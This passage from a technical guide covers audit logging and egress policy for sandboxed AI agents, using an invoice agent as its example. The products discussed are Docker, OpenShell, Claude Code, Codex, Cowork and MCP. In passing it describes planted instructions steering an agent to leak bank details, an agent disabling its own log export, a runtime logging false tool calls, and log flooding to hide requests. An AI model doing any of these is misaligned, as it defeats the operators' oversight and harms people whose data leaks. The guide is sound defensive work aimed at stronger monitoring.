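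Docker therefore allows the call only if it has both the organization's allow rule and the developer's approval. With the overlapping rules, by contrast, either one was enough. A log that showed only the approval would make it look as if the developer alone had opened the host, and one that showed only the organization's rule would leave out the developer's part.

When a developer approves a host during one task, it also stays approved for later requests, including those caused by a planted instruction. According to Docker's *Organization policies*, previously approved destinations stay reachable when a policy update adds an approval requirement. An administrator can override a stored approval with a deny rule. A developer can clear all their stored approvals with `sbx policy reset`, but this also deletes their other local rules.

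In OpenShell, by contrast, approval opens a host that the policy did not allow. "Approved" in a log can therefore mean different things, so an investigator has to know whether a broader policy already allowed the destination.

### Calls that pass without a specific allow rule

Sometimes *A(q)* is empty and the call still goes through. Leaving approvals aside, a call passes if at least one of these holds:

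- the platform exempts the destination from the policy
- nothing enforces the policy
- *D(q)* is empty, and either *A(q)* is not empty or the default is to allow

The table shows how this can happen in practice, along with the closely related case of a rule that matches everything.

| How the call passes | Example | What the log should record |
|---|---|---|
| Default of allow | An Azure sandbox with its default action set to `Allow` | No rule matched, and the default allowed the call |
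| Catch-all rule | Docker's "Open" preset | The rule and its pattern, `**` |
| Audit mode | Imam's sample policy before enforcement | The policy's decision, and that nothing enforced it |
| Platform exemption | Foundry's own connections | The exemption, as something separate from the operator's rules |
| No working boundary | A GitLab flow without a sandbox | That the flow started without one |

A default of allow and a catch-all allow rule have the same effect on traffic but can look different in a log. With the catch-all, the log can record a rule, although nobody chose the particular host. A default of deny can also be mistaken for a rule. Docker's list of policies includes a row called `default-deny-all`, which Docker explains is only the fallback for requests that no policy decides. It never overrides an allow rule, whereas under deny-wins an actual deny rule for every host would block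 everything.

Records made in audit mode are the easiest to misread, because a "deny" decision there doesn't mean the request was blocked. Docker's reference describes one sample record as a request blocked by a deny rule. The record does have the decision "deny" and identifies a matching deny rule, but its enforcement mode is `audit`, which by Docker's own definition would have let the request through.

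In audit mode, the log should also record any rule that matches a call. Suppose the invoice agent calls the vendor API and the upload host. Both calls go through, but only the vendor call matches an allow rule, so enforcement would block only the upload. If the log gave "audit mode" as the reason for both, the operator could not tell which one to investigate.

Platform exemptions, such as Foundry's required connections, come from the vendor, so an operator who reviews only their own rules will not find them. GitLab's sandbox always allows four destinations, which a project cannot remove: `localhost`, the machine that hosts the container, the customer's GitLab site, and the service that runs GitLab's agent workflows. For customers of the public site, GitLab gives `gitlab.com` and `*.gitlab.com` as examples of the customer's site. Many unrelated organizations share that site, so it has the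 same weakness as the shared hosting described earlier. The exemption is hard to avoid because a GitLab agent needs GitLab to do its job. But if private data leaves through it, the investigator shouldn't look for a colleague who wrote a bad rule.

A policy can also exist without anything to enforce it. Azure's sandboxes have a traffic inspection setting. According to Microsoft Azure, when this is set to `None`, all traffic bypasses the proxy and the egress policy, even if the policy's default action is `Deny`. At `Partial`, the proxy handles only selected HTTPS hosts, and deny rules do not work. An operator who reads the rules but not this setting could believe that the sandbox denies everything by default.

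In these cases the proxy has no decision to log, so the evidence must come from elsewhere, such as the warning in GitLab's job log. Docker produces audit records only for developers under an enforced organization policy, according to Docker's *Audit logs*. If a developer outside the policy runs the invoice agent with the "Open" preset, the agent can reach the upload host without leaving a record in the organization's audit log.

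## What the record of an allowed call contains

If a boundary decides on a call, its record should show who made the call, what it requested, where it went, which rule allowed it, which version of the policy contained that rule, and whether anything enforced the decision. Docker's and OpenShell's records contain most of this information, but neither format includes the policy version.

### One complete record

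Suppose the invoice agent's `finance-client` reads payment P-1042 under the OpenShell policy shown earlier. A complete record of the proxy's decision could look like this invented example:

```json
{
  "decision_id": "d-7f31",
  "time": "2026-11-03T09:14:07.221Z",
  "who": {
    "owner": "accounts-payable",
    "agent": "invoice-agent",
    "sandbox": "inv-03",
    "program": "/usr/local/bin/finance-client"
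  },
  "what": { "method": "GET", "path": "/payments/P-1042" },
  "where": { "host": "finance.contoso.example", "port": 443 },
  "policy": {
    "version": "sha256:9c41e0...",
    "matched_allow": ["allow-finance"],
    "matched_deny": [],
    "errors": [],
    "decision": "allow"
  },
  "approval": null,
  "enforcement": "enforce",
  "effect": "forwarded"
}
```

The record stores matching rules in lists because several may apply. The `errors` list contains rules that the engine skipped, as Cedar does when evaluating a rule causes an error. The version is a digest of the whole policy, so an investigator can check that an archived copy is the right one.

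The `decision` field records the policy's verdict, and `effect` records what the proxy did with the request. If the agent contacted the upload host while the policy was in audit mode, `decision` would be `deny` but `effect` would be `forwarded`, so someone looking for a leak should search on `effect`. A value of `forwarded` means only that the proxy passed the request on. A destination such as the finance API could still have refused it.

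A proxy usually has no information about which tool call led to a request. The agent runtime writes the tool's name and the source of its approval in a separate record.

### Docker's and OpenShell's fields

OpenShell's records follow the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open standard for security logs. The table compares the fields in Docker's record reference with those in NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export*, which includes a sample from October 2026.

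| Question | Docker | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | `username`, `hostname`, `sandbox_id`, `agent` | `device.container` (the sandbox), `actor.process` (the program) |
| What? | `http_request.method` and `path`, in a separate record | Method and URL, in a separate HTTP record |
| Where? | `resource_id` | `dst_endpoint` |
| Which rule? | `policy_rule`, `policy_id`, `policy_source` | `firewall_rule` |
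| Which policy version? | No field | No field |
| Was it enforced? | `enforcement_mode` | `action` and `disposition` |

Docker's record identifies the developer but has no field for the program that opened the connection. OpenShell's record identifies the program and the sandbox but not a person, so an investigator who needs to know who started the sandbox has to look for the `CreateSandbox` call in a separate log produced by OpenShell's gateway, the service that manages the sandboxes.

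### Reading Docker's record

`policy_rule` holds the name of the rule that matched, or `default-deny` if none did. The name may not mean much on its own. In Docker's October sample it is `local:` followed by a long identifier, so an operator who deletes the rule needs a saved copy to know what it contained. `policy_id` identifies the policy, and `policy_source` shows whether it was remote, local or part of the system.

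When Docker denies a request, it records a written reason and a code that shows whether the cause was a matching deny rule, default deny, an expired copy of the policy or a failed evaluation. It records neither for an allowed request, so most of the explanation has to come from `policy_rule`.

When a destination needs approval, Docker blocks the first request and writes a record with the decision `AUDIT_DECISION_APPROVAL_REQUIRED`. If the developer approves, Docker writes a second record with `AUDIT_DECISION_APPROVAL_ALLOW`. This second record shows only that the developer gave permission, because Docker doesn't retry the blocked request. Any data would leave in a later request, which needs its own record.

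For an MCP tool, the same value describes the call itself, because Docker evaluates an approved MCP request again and records that evaluation as `AUDIT_DECISION_APPROVAL_ALLOW`. A search for that value therefore returns both actual calls and permissions that may never have been used. The `action_type` field helps separate them.

A developer can also dismiss a network request without answering, and Docker then writes no second record. If a developer approves a request but Docker cannot apply the approval, Docker records the decision as `AUDIT_DECISION_DENY` and attaches the approval details. Counting every record with those details would therefore give the wrong number of approvals.

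### Docker's "deny" in audit mode

The earlier example of a "deny" in audit mode is worth reading field by field. These are its main fields, without the long identifiers:

```json
{
  "decision": "AUDIT_DECISION_DENY",
  "resource_id": "example.com:443",
  "policy_source": "local",
  "policy_denial_code": "POLICY_DENIAL_CODE_POLICY_DENY",
  "enforcement_mode": "audit"
}
```

The denial code shows that a deny rule matched, so this was not a default denial. But the connection to `example.com` presumably went ahead because the mode is `audit`, even though a caption describes the request as blocked.

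The caption could still be correct if local deny rules block requests while the organization's policy is in audit mode. This is possible because Docker defines `enforce` as enforcing the organization's policy, and the rule in this sample is local. But Docker's definition of `audit` makes no exception for local rules, so an investigator should assume that the data may have left until there is other evidence.

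A record of the outcome would answer the question. Docker's schema has a category for outcomes, but according to Docker's overview, the audit logs for its sandboxes cover only policy decisions and the start and end of sessions. The investigator could check the destination's log, if they have access, or repeat the request against a harmless host with the same kind of rule in the same mode.

`enforcement_mode` can also be `off`, which means the organization's controls were not active. The field is missing from records that resolve a network approval, so a search for everything that was not enforced shouldn't treat a missing mode as `off`.

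### Reading OpenShell's record

OpenShell writes each event as a short line for people to read and, if the operator turns this on, as a full JSON record. In the format that NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* describes, the payment lookup would produce roughly these two lines, without their timestamps:

```text
OCSF NET:OPEN [INFO] ALLOWED /usr/local/bin/finance-client(58) -> finance.contoso.example:443 [policy:allow_finance engine:opa]
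OCSF HTTP:GET [INFO] ALLOWED GET https://finance.contoso.example/payments/P-1042 [policy:allow_finance engine:opa]
```

The first line records the connection and is the only one that includes the program's name and, in brackets, its process number. The second line records the request inside that connection and adds the method and path. `engine:opa` means that Open Policy Agent, OpenShell's policy engine, made the decision.

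In the JSON record, the rule appears like this:

```json
"firewall_rule": { "name": "allow_finance", "type": "opa" }
```

Despite the field's name, `allow_finance` is a whole entry in the policy, with its hosts, programs and request rules. If an operator put both of the invoice agent's hosts in one entry, the record would not show which part matched, and the operator would have to work it out from the destination. Small entries with descriptive names make the log more informative and access tighter.

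The program in the record may also be one that the entry doesn't list, such as `curl`, if OpenShell accepted it because one of its ancestors is listed. NVIDIA's samples of allowed connections don't show the ancestors. An investigator who finds this mismatch should look for the process that started the program before assuming that someone changed the policy.

OpenShell's record of enforcement is easier to read than Docker's, at least in the case NVIDIA describes. If OpenShell fails to evaluate a request rule in audit mode, it sets `action` to `Other` and `disposition` to `Allowed`, because the request goes ahead. With enforcement on, the same error produces `Denied`. `disposition` therefore serves the same purpose as `effect` in the invented record. A search for refused requests needs to check only that field, but the record has no separate field for the mode.

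The format has changed during 2026, so old searches may need revision. In the April version of NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export*, a denied connection had a `firewall_rule` whose name was a dash. The current sample leaves out the `firewall_rule` object, so a search for the dash would miss that record.

### Finding the policy version

In Docker's record, `schema_version`, `app_version` and `policy_type` don't change when an administrator edits a rule, so they can't be used to tell one version of a policy from another. `schema_version` is the version of the record format, `app_version` is the version of the Docker software, and `policy_type` is the kind of policy, such as `AllowList:V0`. `policy_id` identifies a policy but not the rules it contained at a given time.

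OpenShell logs a fingerprint of the policy when it loads one, in a separate event:

```text
OCSF CONFIG:LOADED [INFO] Policy reloaded successfully [policy_hash:0cc0c2b525573c07]
```

An investigator has to match decisions to versions by time. If a sandbox loaded policies with fingerprints *p₁, p₂, ...* at times *t₁ < t₂ < ...*, then the version behind a decision at time *t* is

*p_k, where k = max{ i : t_i ≤ t }*

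The policy that applied to a call is the last one the sandbox loaded before the decision. Identifying it this way works well if the log is complete. Suppose the sandbox loaded one policy at 09:00 and a second, which widened `allow_finance`, at 10:00. If the 10:00 event is missing, the investigator will match a call at 10:30 to the 09:00 policy. The entry has the same name in both policies, so the record of the call would not reveal the mistake.

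The relevant time for matching a call to a policy version is when the sandbox loaded that version. OpenShell's gateway also logs edits to a policy, but a running sandbox checks for changes every ten seconds by default, so it can briefly continue under the old version. Docker's timing is less certain. A developer's machine works from a cached copy of the policy and refuses requests once that copy expires, so an allowed request may have passed under rules that the administrator had already replaced. Docker's schema includes an event for policy synchronization, which could narrow down when the machine received the new rules.

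Open Policy Agent's decision log includes the policy's revision in every event, which is clearly the better design. An OpenShell operator can get much the same result for allowed calls by adding a revision number to each entry's name, such as `allow_finance_r12`, because the record of an allowed call includes the name of the entry that matched. If a refused call matched no entry, its record has no such name, so the investigator still has to work out the policy version from the time of the call. A script should rename the entries whenever someone publishes a policy, since people will forget. The operator also has to keep the old policies, because a fingerprint is useless without the file it came from.

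### Who approved the tool call

Agent runtimes write their own records of whether a tool could run. Claude Code can export these through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a collecting server. Its `tool_decision` event contains the decision and a field called `source`. As of September 2026, Anthropic documents six values:

| `source` | Origin of the decision |
|---|---|
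| `config` | Claude Code decided without asking, or the request for permission failed |
| `hook` | A hook returned the decision |
| `user_permanent` | The user approved and chose not to be asked again |
| `user_temporary` | The user approved once, or for the rest of the session |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt |
| `user_reject` | The user refused |

The `config` value is too broad to identify which rule allowed a call. It covers allow and deny rules from the project, the user and the organization, as well as command-line options, the permission mode, approvals from earlier in the session, and tools that Claude Code treats as safe. Anthropic confirms that the event doesn't indicate which of these applied, though an investigator can still tell that nobody answered a prompt for that call.

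`user_permanent` can mislead in the other direction. In an interactive session, Claude Code uses it only when the user makes the choice, and later calls that match the saved rule appear as `config`. In a non-interactive session, the later calls also appear as `user_permanent`. If the invoice agent runs overnight this way, its log may show many user approvals that all come from a rule somebody saved earlier, even though nobody was there to approve the calls.

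By default, Claude Code records the name of any tool from a user-configured MCP server as `mcp_tool`, so a payment lookup and a payment change look the same in the record. Setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` adds the names of the server and the tool.

An operator who needs to know which rule decided a call can write a hook that makes the decision and logs the name of the rule it applied. The hook receives the same `tool_use_id` that Claude Code puts in its event, so the operator can easily match the two records. This takes some programming, but it is currently the most direct way to get a rule name for each tool call in Claude Code.

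Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar event, `codex.tool_decision`. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, as of June 2026, the event records whether Codex approved or denied the call and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. Codex can send some approval requests to an automated reviewer instead of a person. A March change to Codex's code, *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026), gave these approvals a third source, `automated_reviewer`. This helps auditors, who would otherwise have trouble telling a person's approval from a model's. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer can make mistakes and is not a deterministic guarantee.

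Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, also has a classifier that can approve calls. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, Cowork reports these decisions with the source `config` but adds a `classifier_verdict` field, whose values include `allow` and `block`. Anyone who filters by source alone will mix the classifier's decisions with those made by fixed rules. Cowork records the name of the classifier's rule in another field, but only if the operator turns on capturing tool details.

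Codex has separate telemetry for its network proxy. In a February description of these events, mcgrew-oai (2026) lists four fields that an operator should read together: scope, decision, source and reason. An event can have the decision `allow` and the reason `not_allowed` if the basic policy would not have allowed the host but a second component, the "decider", overrode it. This is a good way to record an exception because the event preserves both the policy's result and the override.

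### Who can change the log

A log is much more useful as evidence if the agent cannot edit it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the code around the model write every record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They also recommend that this code keep the records in a store the agent cannot modify.

OpenShell now does this for its network decisions. In April 2026 it wrote its JSON log inside the sandbox, but the supervisor now writes the log to its own file system, where a command run in the sandbox cannot read the files.

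Docker's local records come from a background service on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox. But by default on macOS and Linux, the files are in the developer's home directory, where the developer or any unsandboxed program running under the same account could presumably edit or delete them. An organization that wants evidence about its own developers should also use Docker's cloud delivery to keep a second copy elsewhere.

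As of October 2026, according to Anthropic, a repository's settings can turn off Claude Code's log export unless an administrator's managed settings, a settings file given at startup or the surrounding environment fixes that option. They cannot turn telemetry on or choose where it goes. An agent that can edit its repository might therefore be able to stop a later session's logs from being exported. To prevent this, administrators should set `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` and the address of the collecting server in the managed settings.

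Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's configuration, which removes this risk. But its export is off by default, so an operator who hasn't turned it on has no exported record.

Claude Code also doesn't pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts, including MCP servers. If the invoice agent's finance server produces its own records, the operator has to configure where that server sends them. Otherwise the log may show that a tool ran but not what the server then did.

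### Dropped records and retention

A correct decision can be enforced without being recorded. OpenShell's supervisor queues up to 1,024 lines of console output and drops new lines when the queue is full, so that logging never delays enforcement. With JSON export on, each event takes both a short line and a JSON line, so the queue holds roughly half as many events. NVIDIA describes the collection of these records as best-effort.

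This trade-off is sensible for most traffic, but an attacker might push the record of one harmful request out of the log by making thousands of harmless ones. Shah and Kathrotia list flooding among the problems their own design leaves open. For a tool that moves money, the tool's server can write a record to durable storage first and refuse to act if the write fails. The finance API's own log would serve the same purpose.

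Sequence numbers can reveal some lost events. Claude Code numbers its events from 0 each time a process starts, so a jump from 41 to 43 suggests that event 42 is missing. The numbers don't help if the last events are missing, because no later event exists to show the gap.

Records also disappear with age, sometimes quickly. The table draws on Docker's overview and on NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs*.

| Log | Where it is | How long it lasts |
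|---|---|---|
| Docker's local files | The developer's machine | Until somebody deletes them |
| Docker's cloud copy | Docker Cloud | 90 days |
| OpenShell's recent log | The gateway's memory | The latest 2,000 lines per sandbox, until the gateway restarts or the sandbox is deleted |
| OpenShell's log files, under Docker | Temporary storage in the supervisor's container | The latest three daily files, until the container stops |

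OpenShell's default logging is suitable only for troubleshooting. If an operator runs the invoice agent in a new sandbox each night and deletes the sandbox in the morning, the local record is deleted too. NVIDIA recommends sending logs to an external store and says that neither the files nor the gateway is guaranteed to hold a complete history.

Docker's 90-day retention period may also be too short for payments. A vendor whose bank details leaked in January may not notice a fraudulent invoice until May. An operator should base the retention period on how long a leak could stay hidden, and export the records before the product deletes them.

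Docker's service writes its local files under a temporary name and renames each one after five minutes, 1,000 events or 50 MiB, or when the service shuts down cleanly. Docker tells operators to collect only the renamed files. If the service crashes, the last few minutes of events may remain in a temporary file that no collector picks up, so an investigator should look there too.

### Hash chains and signatures

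Neither Docker's field list nor NVIDIA's includes a signature or a link to the previous record. Such a link makes later changes detectable. Let *rᵢ* be the contents of record *i* and *H* a hash function, which turns any text into a short digest that changes if the text does. The log stores with each record

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)*

where *‖* means joining the two pieces of text. Each digest therefore depends on every earlier record. If someone changes record 2, its digest no longer matches, and the mismatch runs through record 3 and everything after it. Removing or reordering records in the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

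The chain alone doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the whole file, because they can change record 2 and then recompute every later digest. To prevent this, the logging program signs each digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker without the secret key cannot produce valid signatures for the altered records.

Shah and Kathrotia describe two such systems. AEGIS sits between the agent and its tools, holds high-risk calls until a person approves them, and records each decision in a signed, hash-chained trail. The Agent Flight Recorder chains its events, groups them into batches, and can publish a single digest of each batch on a public ledger. On synthetic workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records, as well as histories that had split into two versions.

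The Agent Flight Recorder's logging added little overhead, a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Shah and Kathrotia's test version took a median of 22 microseconds to log and check an action. A network request takes far longer than either, so speed is a weak reason to leave the chain out.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed the record and that its contents have not changed since. With the chain, it also proves the record's place in the sequence. It does not prove that the record is true. If a compromised runtime runs `redirect_payment` but logs `get_payment`, the false entry will still have a valid signature. For this reason, Shah and Kathrotia exclude a compromised runtime from their threat model. They also exclude an operator who can rewrite the store.

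The check also can't detect events that the logging program dropped before signing or connections that bypassed the program, because neither leaves a gap in the chain. Someone can also cut off the end of a log, and the shortened chain will still be valid. To detect this, a separate party needs a copy of a digest from after the cut. Regularly publishing digests or sending them to another team also makes it harder for an operator who holds the key to alter past records.

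Signing is most valuable when the log's owner may have to convince someone else, such as an auditor or a customer. For an operator's own investigations, sending the records promptly to a server the agent cannot reach provides most of the benefit and is easier to set up.

Shah and Kathrotia also tested how much the choice of fields matters, using 240 simulated tasks. Half had a planted fault, such as the agent reusing an approval after its state had been restored to an earlier point. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while their fuller records revealed 98.3%. They designed the fuller records to catch these kinds of faults, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice. Even so, one of their fields, a count of how many times the agent has used an approval, would be worth adding for payments. Without it, two payments under one approval can look like two properly approved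 payments.

### Private data in the log

A detailed log can become another place where private data leaks. Docker's records leave out prompts, the agent's output and parameter values. They include the path of a web request but not its query string, the part after the question mark.

Suppose a planted instruction makes the invoice agent send this request to the vendor API:

`GET /search?note=IBAN-X-999`

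Docker would record the method, the host and the path `/search`. Leaving the bank account out of the log protects the vendor, but it also means an investigator cannot use the log to tell this request from an ordinary search. The same is true of a `POST` request that carries the account number in its body.

The protection is also incomplete, because Docker would record the account number if the vendor API put it in the path, as in `/accounts/X-999`. The records identify the developer by name, email address and machine, so an organization has to treat them as personal data even without any content from the call.

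OpenShell's records can also contain content from the command that made the call. NVIDIA's sample record of a denied connection includes the full command, `curl https://github.com`. If a command contained an access token or a bank account number, that could presumably end up in the log. Operators should pass secrets to programs another way, which is good practice anyway because other processes can often read a command line.

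Claude Code and Cowork let the operator choose how much to record. By default, Claude Code leaves out the arguments of tool calls. With `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`, it includes them once the tool has run, but cuts values off after 512 characters. That leaves room for an account number but not a whole document, so private text near the end of a long value would be missing. Current versions of Cowork also send only metadata by default, but this includes the paths of folders the user has connected, which can be sensitive if a folder is named after a client.

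Codex leaves out the user's prompts by default, but its `codex.tool_result` event includes a snippet of the tool's output. For the invoice agent, that output could be a payment record. An operator who checks only the prompt setting could miss this.

Logging the full text of every call is hard to justify for an agent that handles bank details all day, because nearly every entry would be sensitive. But if none of the text is kept, investigators may be unable to tell what was leaked, which is the most important question about a leak. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing the full text in a separate, encrypted or access-controlled place and keeping only a pointer and a digest in the main log. Few people then need access to the text, and the digest shows whether anyone has altered it.

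They also suggest keyed hashes, which only someone with a secret key can compute, for fixed identifiers in the log. The same method could cover account numbers, with the proxy recording the keyed hash of each one it found in a request. If the vendor with account X-999 later reported a fraud, an investigator with the key could hash that number and search the log for the result, without seeing any other account numbers. An ordinary hash would not be safe, because account numbers are short enough for an attacker to try them all.

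The proxy has to find the number first, so this works only for traffic it can decrypt and formats it recognizes. It would miss a number if the model spelled the digits out in words. The size of each request is easier to record and can also reveal a problem. A vendor lookup normally sends a few hundred bytes, so one that sends 40 kilobytes is worth investigating even if the log contains none of its text.

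## Linking a network connection to the tool call that caused it

Suppose the proxy's log shows that `vendor-client` connected to the unfamiliar upload host. To find out why, an investigator needs the tool call that caused the connection. The call's arguments help to show whether the model chose the host, perhaps after reading a planted instruction, or whether the tool's own code did. The proxy's log usually can't identify the call because it records only the program, host and time. The agent runtime's log records the tool name, arguments and call ID, but the two logs normally have no shared field linking their entries.

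Entries in the tool-call log and the proxy log also don't match one to one. A single `npm install` in a shell can open dozens of connections as it downloads packages. If a finance server sends twenty payment lookups over one open connection to the finance API, a proxy that records only tunnels will write one entry for all twenty.

### Two calls and three connections

The easiest way to join the logs is by time. If call *i* starts at *sᵢ* and returns at *eᵢ*, the candidates for a connection opened at time *t* are the calls running at that moment:

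*C(t) = { i : sᵢ ≤ t ≤ eᵢ }*

Suppose the invoice agent makes two calls in parallel. Call 41, `lookup_vendor`, runs from 09:14:07.000 to 09:14:07.600. Call 42, `get_payment`, runs from 09:14:07.200 to 09:14:08.000. The helper library in the vendor tool opens a connection for a background upload just after the tool returns its result. The policy is in audit mode, so the upload goes through.

| Connection opened | Destination | Actual cause | Time window gives | Per-call identifier gives |
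|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:07.050 | `vendors.contoso.example` | Call 41 | Call 41 | Call 41 |
| 09:14:07.400 | `finance.contoso.example` | Call 42 | Call 41 or 42 | Call 42 |
| 09:14:07.700 | The upload host | Call 41 | Call 42 | Call 41 |

The time window matches the vendor connection to the correct tool call. It doesn't identify which call made the finance connection, but the host name does. It matches the upload, the most important connection, to the wrong call. This mistake is easy to miss because the window returns only one candidate. An investigator who accepted that candidate would look for a fault in the payment tool while the vendor tool kept uploading.

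Adding a grace period after each call helps a little. With 200 milliseconds added, call 41's window lasts until 09:14:07.800, so the upload has two candidate calls instead of only the wrong one. A longer period covers slower background work but leaves more connections with multiple candidates, and no reasonable length covers a job that runs an hour later. Clock errors can also add candidates. If the proxy's clock were 200 milliseconds fast, even the vendor connection would have two.

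Time windows are good enough for an agent that makes one call at a time and whose tools leave nothing running afterwards. For any other agent, the approach in the last column of the table is worth some effort, and there are several ways to get an identifier to the proxy.

### Process and parent process

If the runtime starts a new process for each call and logs the process ID, the operator can match that ID to the one in the proxy's log. In the example, `vendor-client` might be process 58 and `finance-client` process 61. The upload comes from process 58, so it belongs to call 41 even though that call has returned.

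A shell command may start other programs that make the connections, so the investigator has to follow the chain of parents back to the process the runtime started. If a background process's parent exits, Linux gives the process a new parent, often process 1, and the link to the original command is lost unless it was logged earlier. Linux also reuses process numbers. Putting each call in its own control group, a Linux mechanism for tracking and limiting a set of processes, avoids both problems because children stay in the group after their parent exits.

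None of this works for a tool server that handles many calls in one process, which the current MCP specification makes the normal arrangement. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lets a client mix unrelated requests on one connection and forbids a server from assuming that a connection or process corresponds to one conversation. The specification also advises clients not to start and stop a local server for each task. If both calls in the example went through one such server, all three connections would come from the same process.

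### A separate credential or sandbox for each call

A runtime can instead give each call its own password for the proxy. It puts the password in the proxy address that it passes to the tool's process:

`HTTPS_PROXY=http://call-41:SECRET@127.0.0.1:3128`

Programs that support proxy passwords send this one with their `CONNECT` request, outside the encrypted tunnel, so the proxy can log `call-41` without decrypting anything. Child processes inherit the variable, so the proxy would still attribute the background upload to call 41. After the call returns, the proxy should keep accepting the password if the operator wants to allow background connections, and reject it otherwise.

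If a program keeps a tunnel open and sends a later call's request through it, the proxy wrongly attributes that request to the call that opened the tunnel. A long-running server has a similar problem because it keeps using the environment variables it received when it started. A hostile program might also read another call's password if both run under the same user account.

Running each call in its own sandbox is more reliable. Each sandbox has its own route to the proxy, so the proxy can identify the call by the route, whatever the program sends. Calls cannot share a tunnel, and a background process stays inside the sandbox where it started. However, calls start more slowly, and one call can't leave anything in memory for the next, such as a logged-in session. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for shell commands in an agent that handles bank details, but it's awkward for a tool that depends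 on a long-lived server.

### Trace identifiers

Distributed tracing gives each request a trace ID that travels with it from program to program. The basic unit of a trace is the span, a timed record of one operation. Each span has the trace ID, its own ID and usually the ID of its parent span, so the spans form a tree.

MCP has a place for these identifiers in `_meta`, a part of each message for extra information. Here is call 41, without the other fields that the protocol requires:

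```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "lookup_vendor",
    "arguments": { "vendor": "V-208" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a9042d84b6fa3e0915d2c68f714-5b20e1c947ad0041-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The `traceparent` value contains a format version, the 32-digit trace ID, the 16-digit ID of the runtime's span for this call, and a flag indicating that the runtime may have recorded the trace. When the server contacts the vendor API, it can send a `traceparent` header with the same trace ID. A proxy that decrypts the request can log that header.

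Because the identifier belongs to the request, it still works when several calls share a connection or a process. But the tool's code has to pass it on. Background work often starts without it, and a helper library that makes its own requests may never add it. The upload in the example could arrive without an identifier for these reasons. An operator should treat a missing identifier as a reason to investigate, and use the process number instead.

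The trace ID alone may also not identify a single tool call. If the runtime starts one trace for each user request, calls 41 and 42 share a trace ID and differ only in their span IDs. The server normally puts its own span ID in the outgoing header, so an investigator needs the server's span to get from the connection back to call 41. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces to save money, and a discarded span breaks the link. An operator who wants to use traces as evidence should keep all of the agent's traces, or start a new trace for each tool call.

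A program can also copy or invent a `traceparent`, so it shows where a connection came from only if the program is honest. The route from a separate sandbox is better evidence of origin because it is hard to fake.

| Method | Parallel calls | Background processes | Reused connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time window | Several candidates | Points to whichever call is running later | Gives only the time the connection opened |
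| Process identity | Works if each call has its own process | Works if a log or control group preserves the link | Identifies the process but not the call |
| Proxy password per call | Works if each call starts a new process | Usually works, through inheritance | Points to the call that opened the connection |
| Sandbox per call | Works | Works | Cannot occur between calls |
| Trace identifier | Works if the tool forwards it | Often lost | Works if the proxy can read each request |

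For the invoice agent, the best combination is probably a new process for each call, a proxy password, and a trace identifier for servers that stay running.

### Identifiers in Docker's and OpenShell's records

Docker's audit records have separate types for a tool call (`tool_invocation`), a connection (`network_egress`) and a web request (`http_request`), but no shared ID links the three. The documented `audit_session_id` identifies one run of the background service that writes the records, so it is the same for every decision in that run. The `approval_request_id` links a blocked network request to the developer's approval, but it doesn't link that approval to the later request that used it, and it doesn't appear in the records of approved or declined MCP requests.

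That leaves `sandbox_id` and the time. An operator can make `sandbox_id` much more useful by creating a new sandbox for each task, or for each call where the start-up time is acceptable. Restarting an old sandbox isn't enough, because it keeps the same ID.

OpenShell makes it easier to link a connection to a tool call because it records the program and process number for each connection. A runtime that logs the numbers of the processes it starts can match them to OpenShell's records, as long as both logs use the sandbox's own numbering. But in the short log format, the line for a web request has no process number. If two programs have tunnels open to the same host, those lines don't show which program sent which request.

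NVIDIA documents a response to refused connections that gives the path of the program that made the request and, in the sample, its ancestor processes. The program receives this response, so it may end up in the tool's output and then in the runtime's log. Allowed connections don't produce this response, which makes them harder to trace. OpenShell also logs process launches, but the sample entry has only a name and a number and doesn't identify the parent process. Neither product's documented fields include a tool-call ID or a trace ID.

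### A call to a server on another machine

Now suppose a software company hosts the vendor lookup as an MCP server. The operator's proxy records a connection to the company's server. If the server then contacts another host, that connection starts on the company's machine and passes through the company's network, so it doesn't appear in the operator's logs.

To follow the call further, both sides need to log the same identifier. The message's `id` is not enough, because Model Context Protocol only requires it to differ from those of the sender's other requests that are still waiting for a response. A client can reuse an `id` later, and two clients can use the same one at the same time. Many servers also issued a session ID until July. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the July revision removed it so that any copy of a server can handle any request. A gateway can read the new `Mcp-Name`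 header to find which tool a request is for, but not which call it belongs to.

A single call can also involve several requests:

- **Lost connections.** If the response stream breaks, the client must send the request again with a new ID, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. The server may already have acted on the original, so one intended payment could become two.
- **Questions to the user.** A server that needs more information returns a question, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer. A different copy of the server may handle the repeat.
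- **Long tasks.** A server can reply with a task handle and keep working. Its outside connections may then open long after the first response, so both sides should log the handle with the trace ID.

A `traceparent` in `_meta` can link all of these if the client reuses the trace ID. Because the key names are fixed, a trace can run from the agent runtime through the server to whatever the server calls next. The proposal that added the keys was meant to fix their names. According to Model Context Protocol, traces and log correlation would have broken if some libraries had used a prefixed name instead.

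The trace identifier is in `_meta`, which is part of the message body, so a gateway that authorizes calls from their HTTP headers alone won't find it unless the client also sends it as a header. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output have no HTTP headers, which is a good reason to keep the identifier in the body as well.

The operator cannot force the software company to log anything. If the company discards the trace ID, the operator can prove only that the call reached the server. For a server that handles bank details, the contract should require the company to log the trace ID with each outside connection and to produce those records on request. Running the server in the operator's own container is better still, if the company allows it.

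### What OpenTelemetry standardizes

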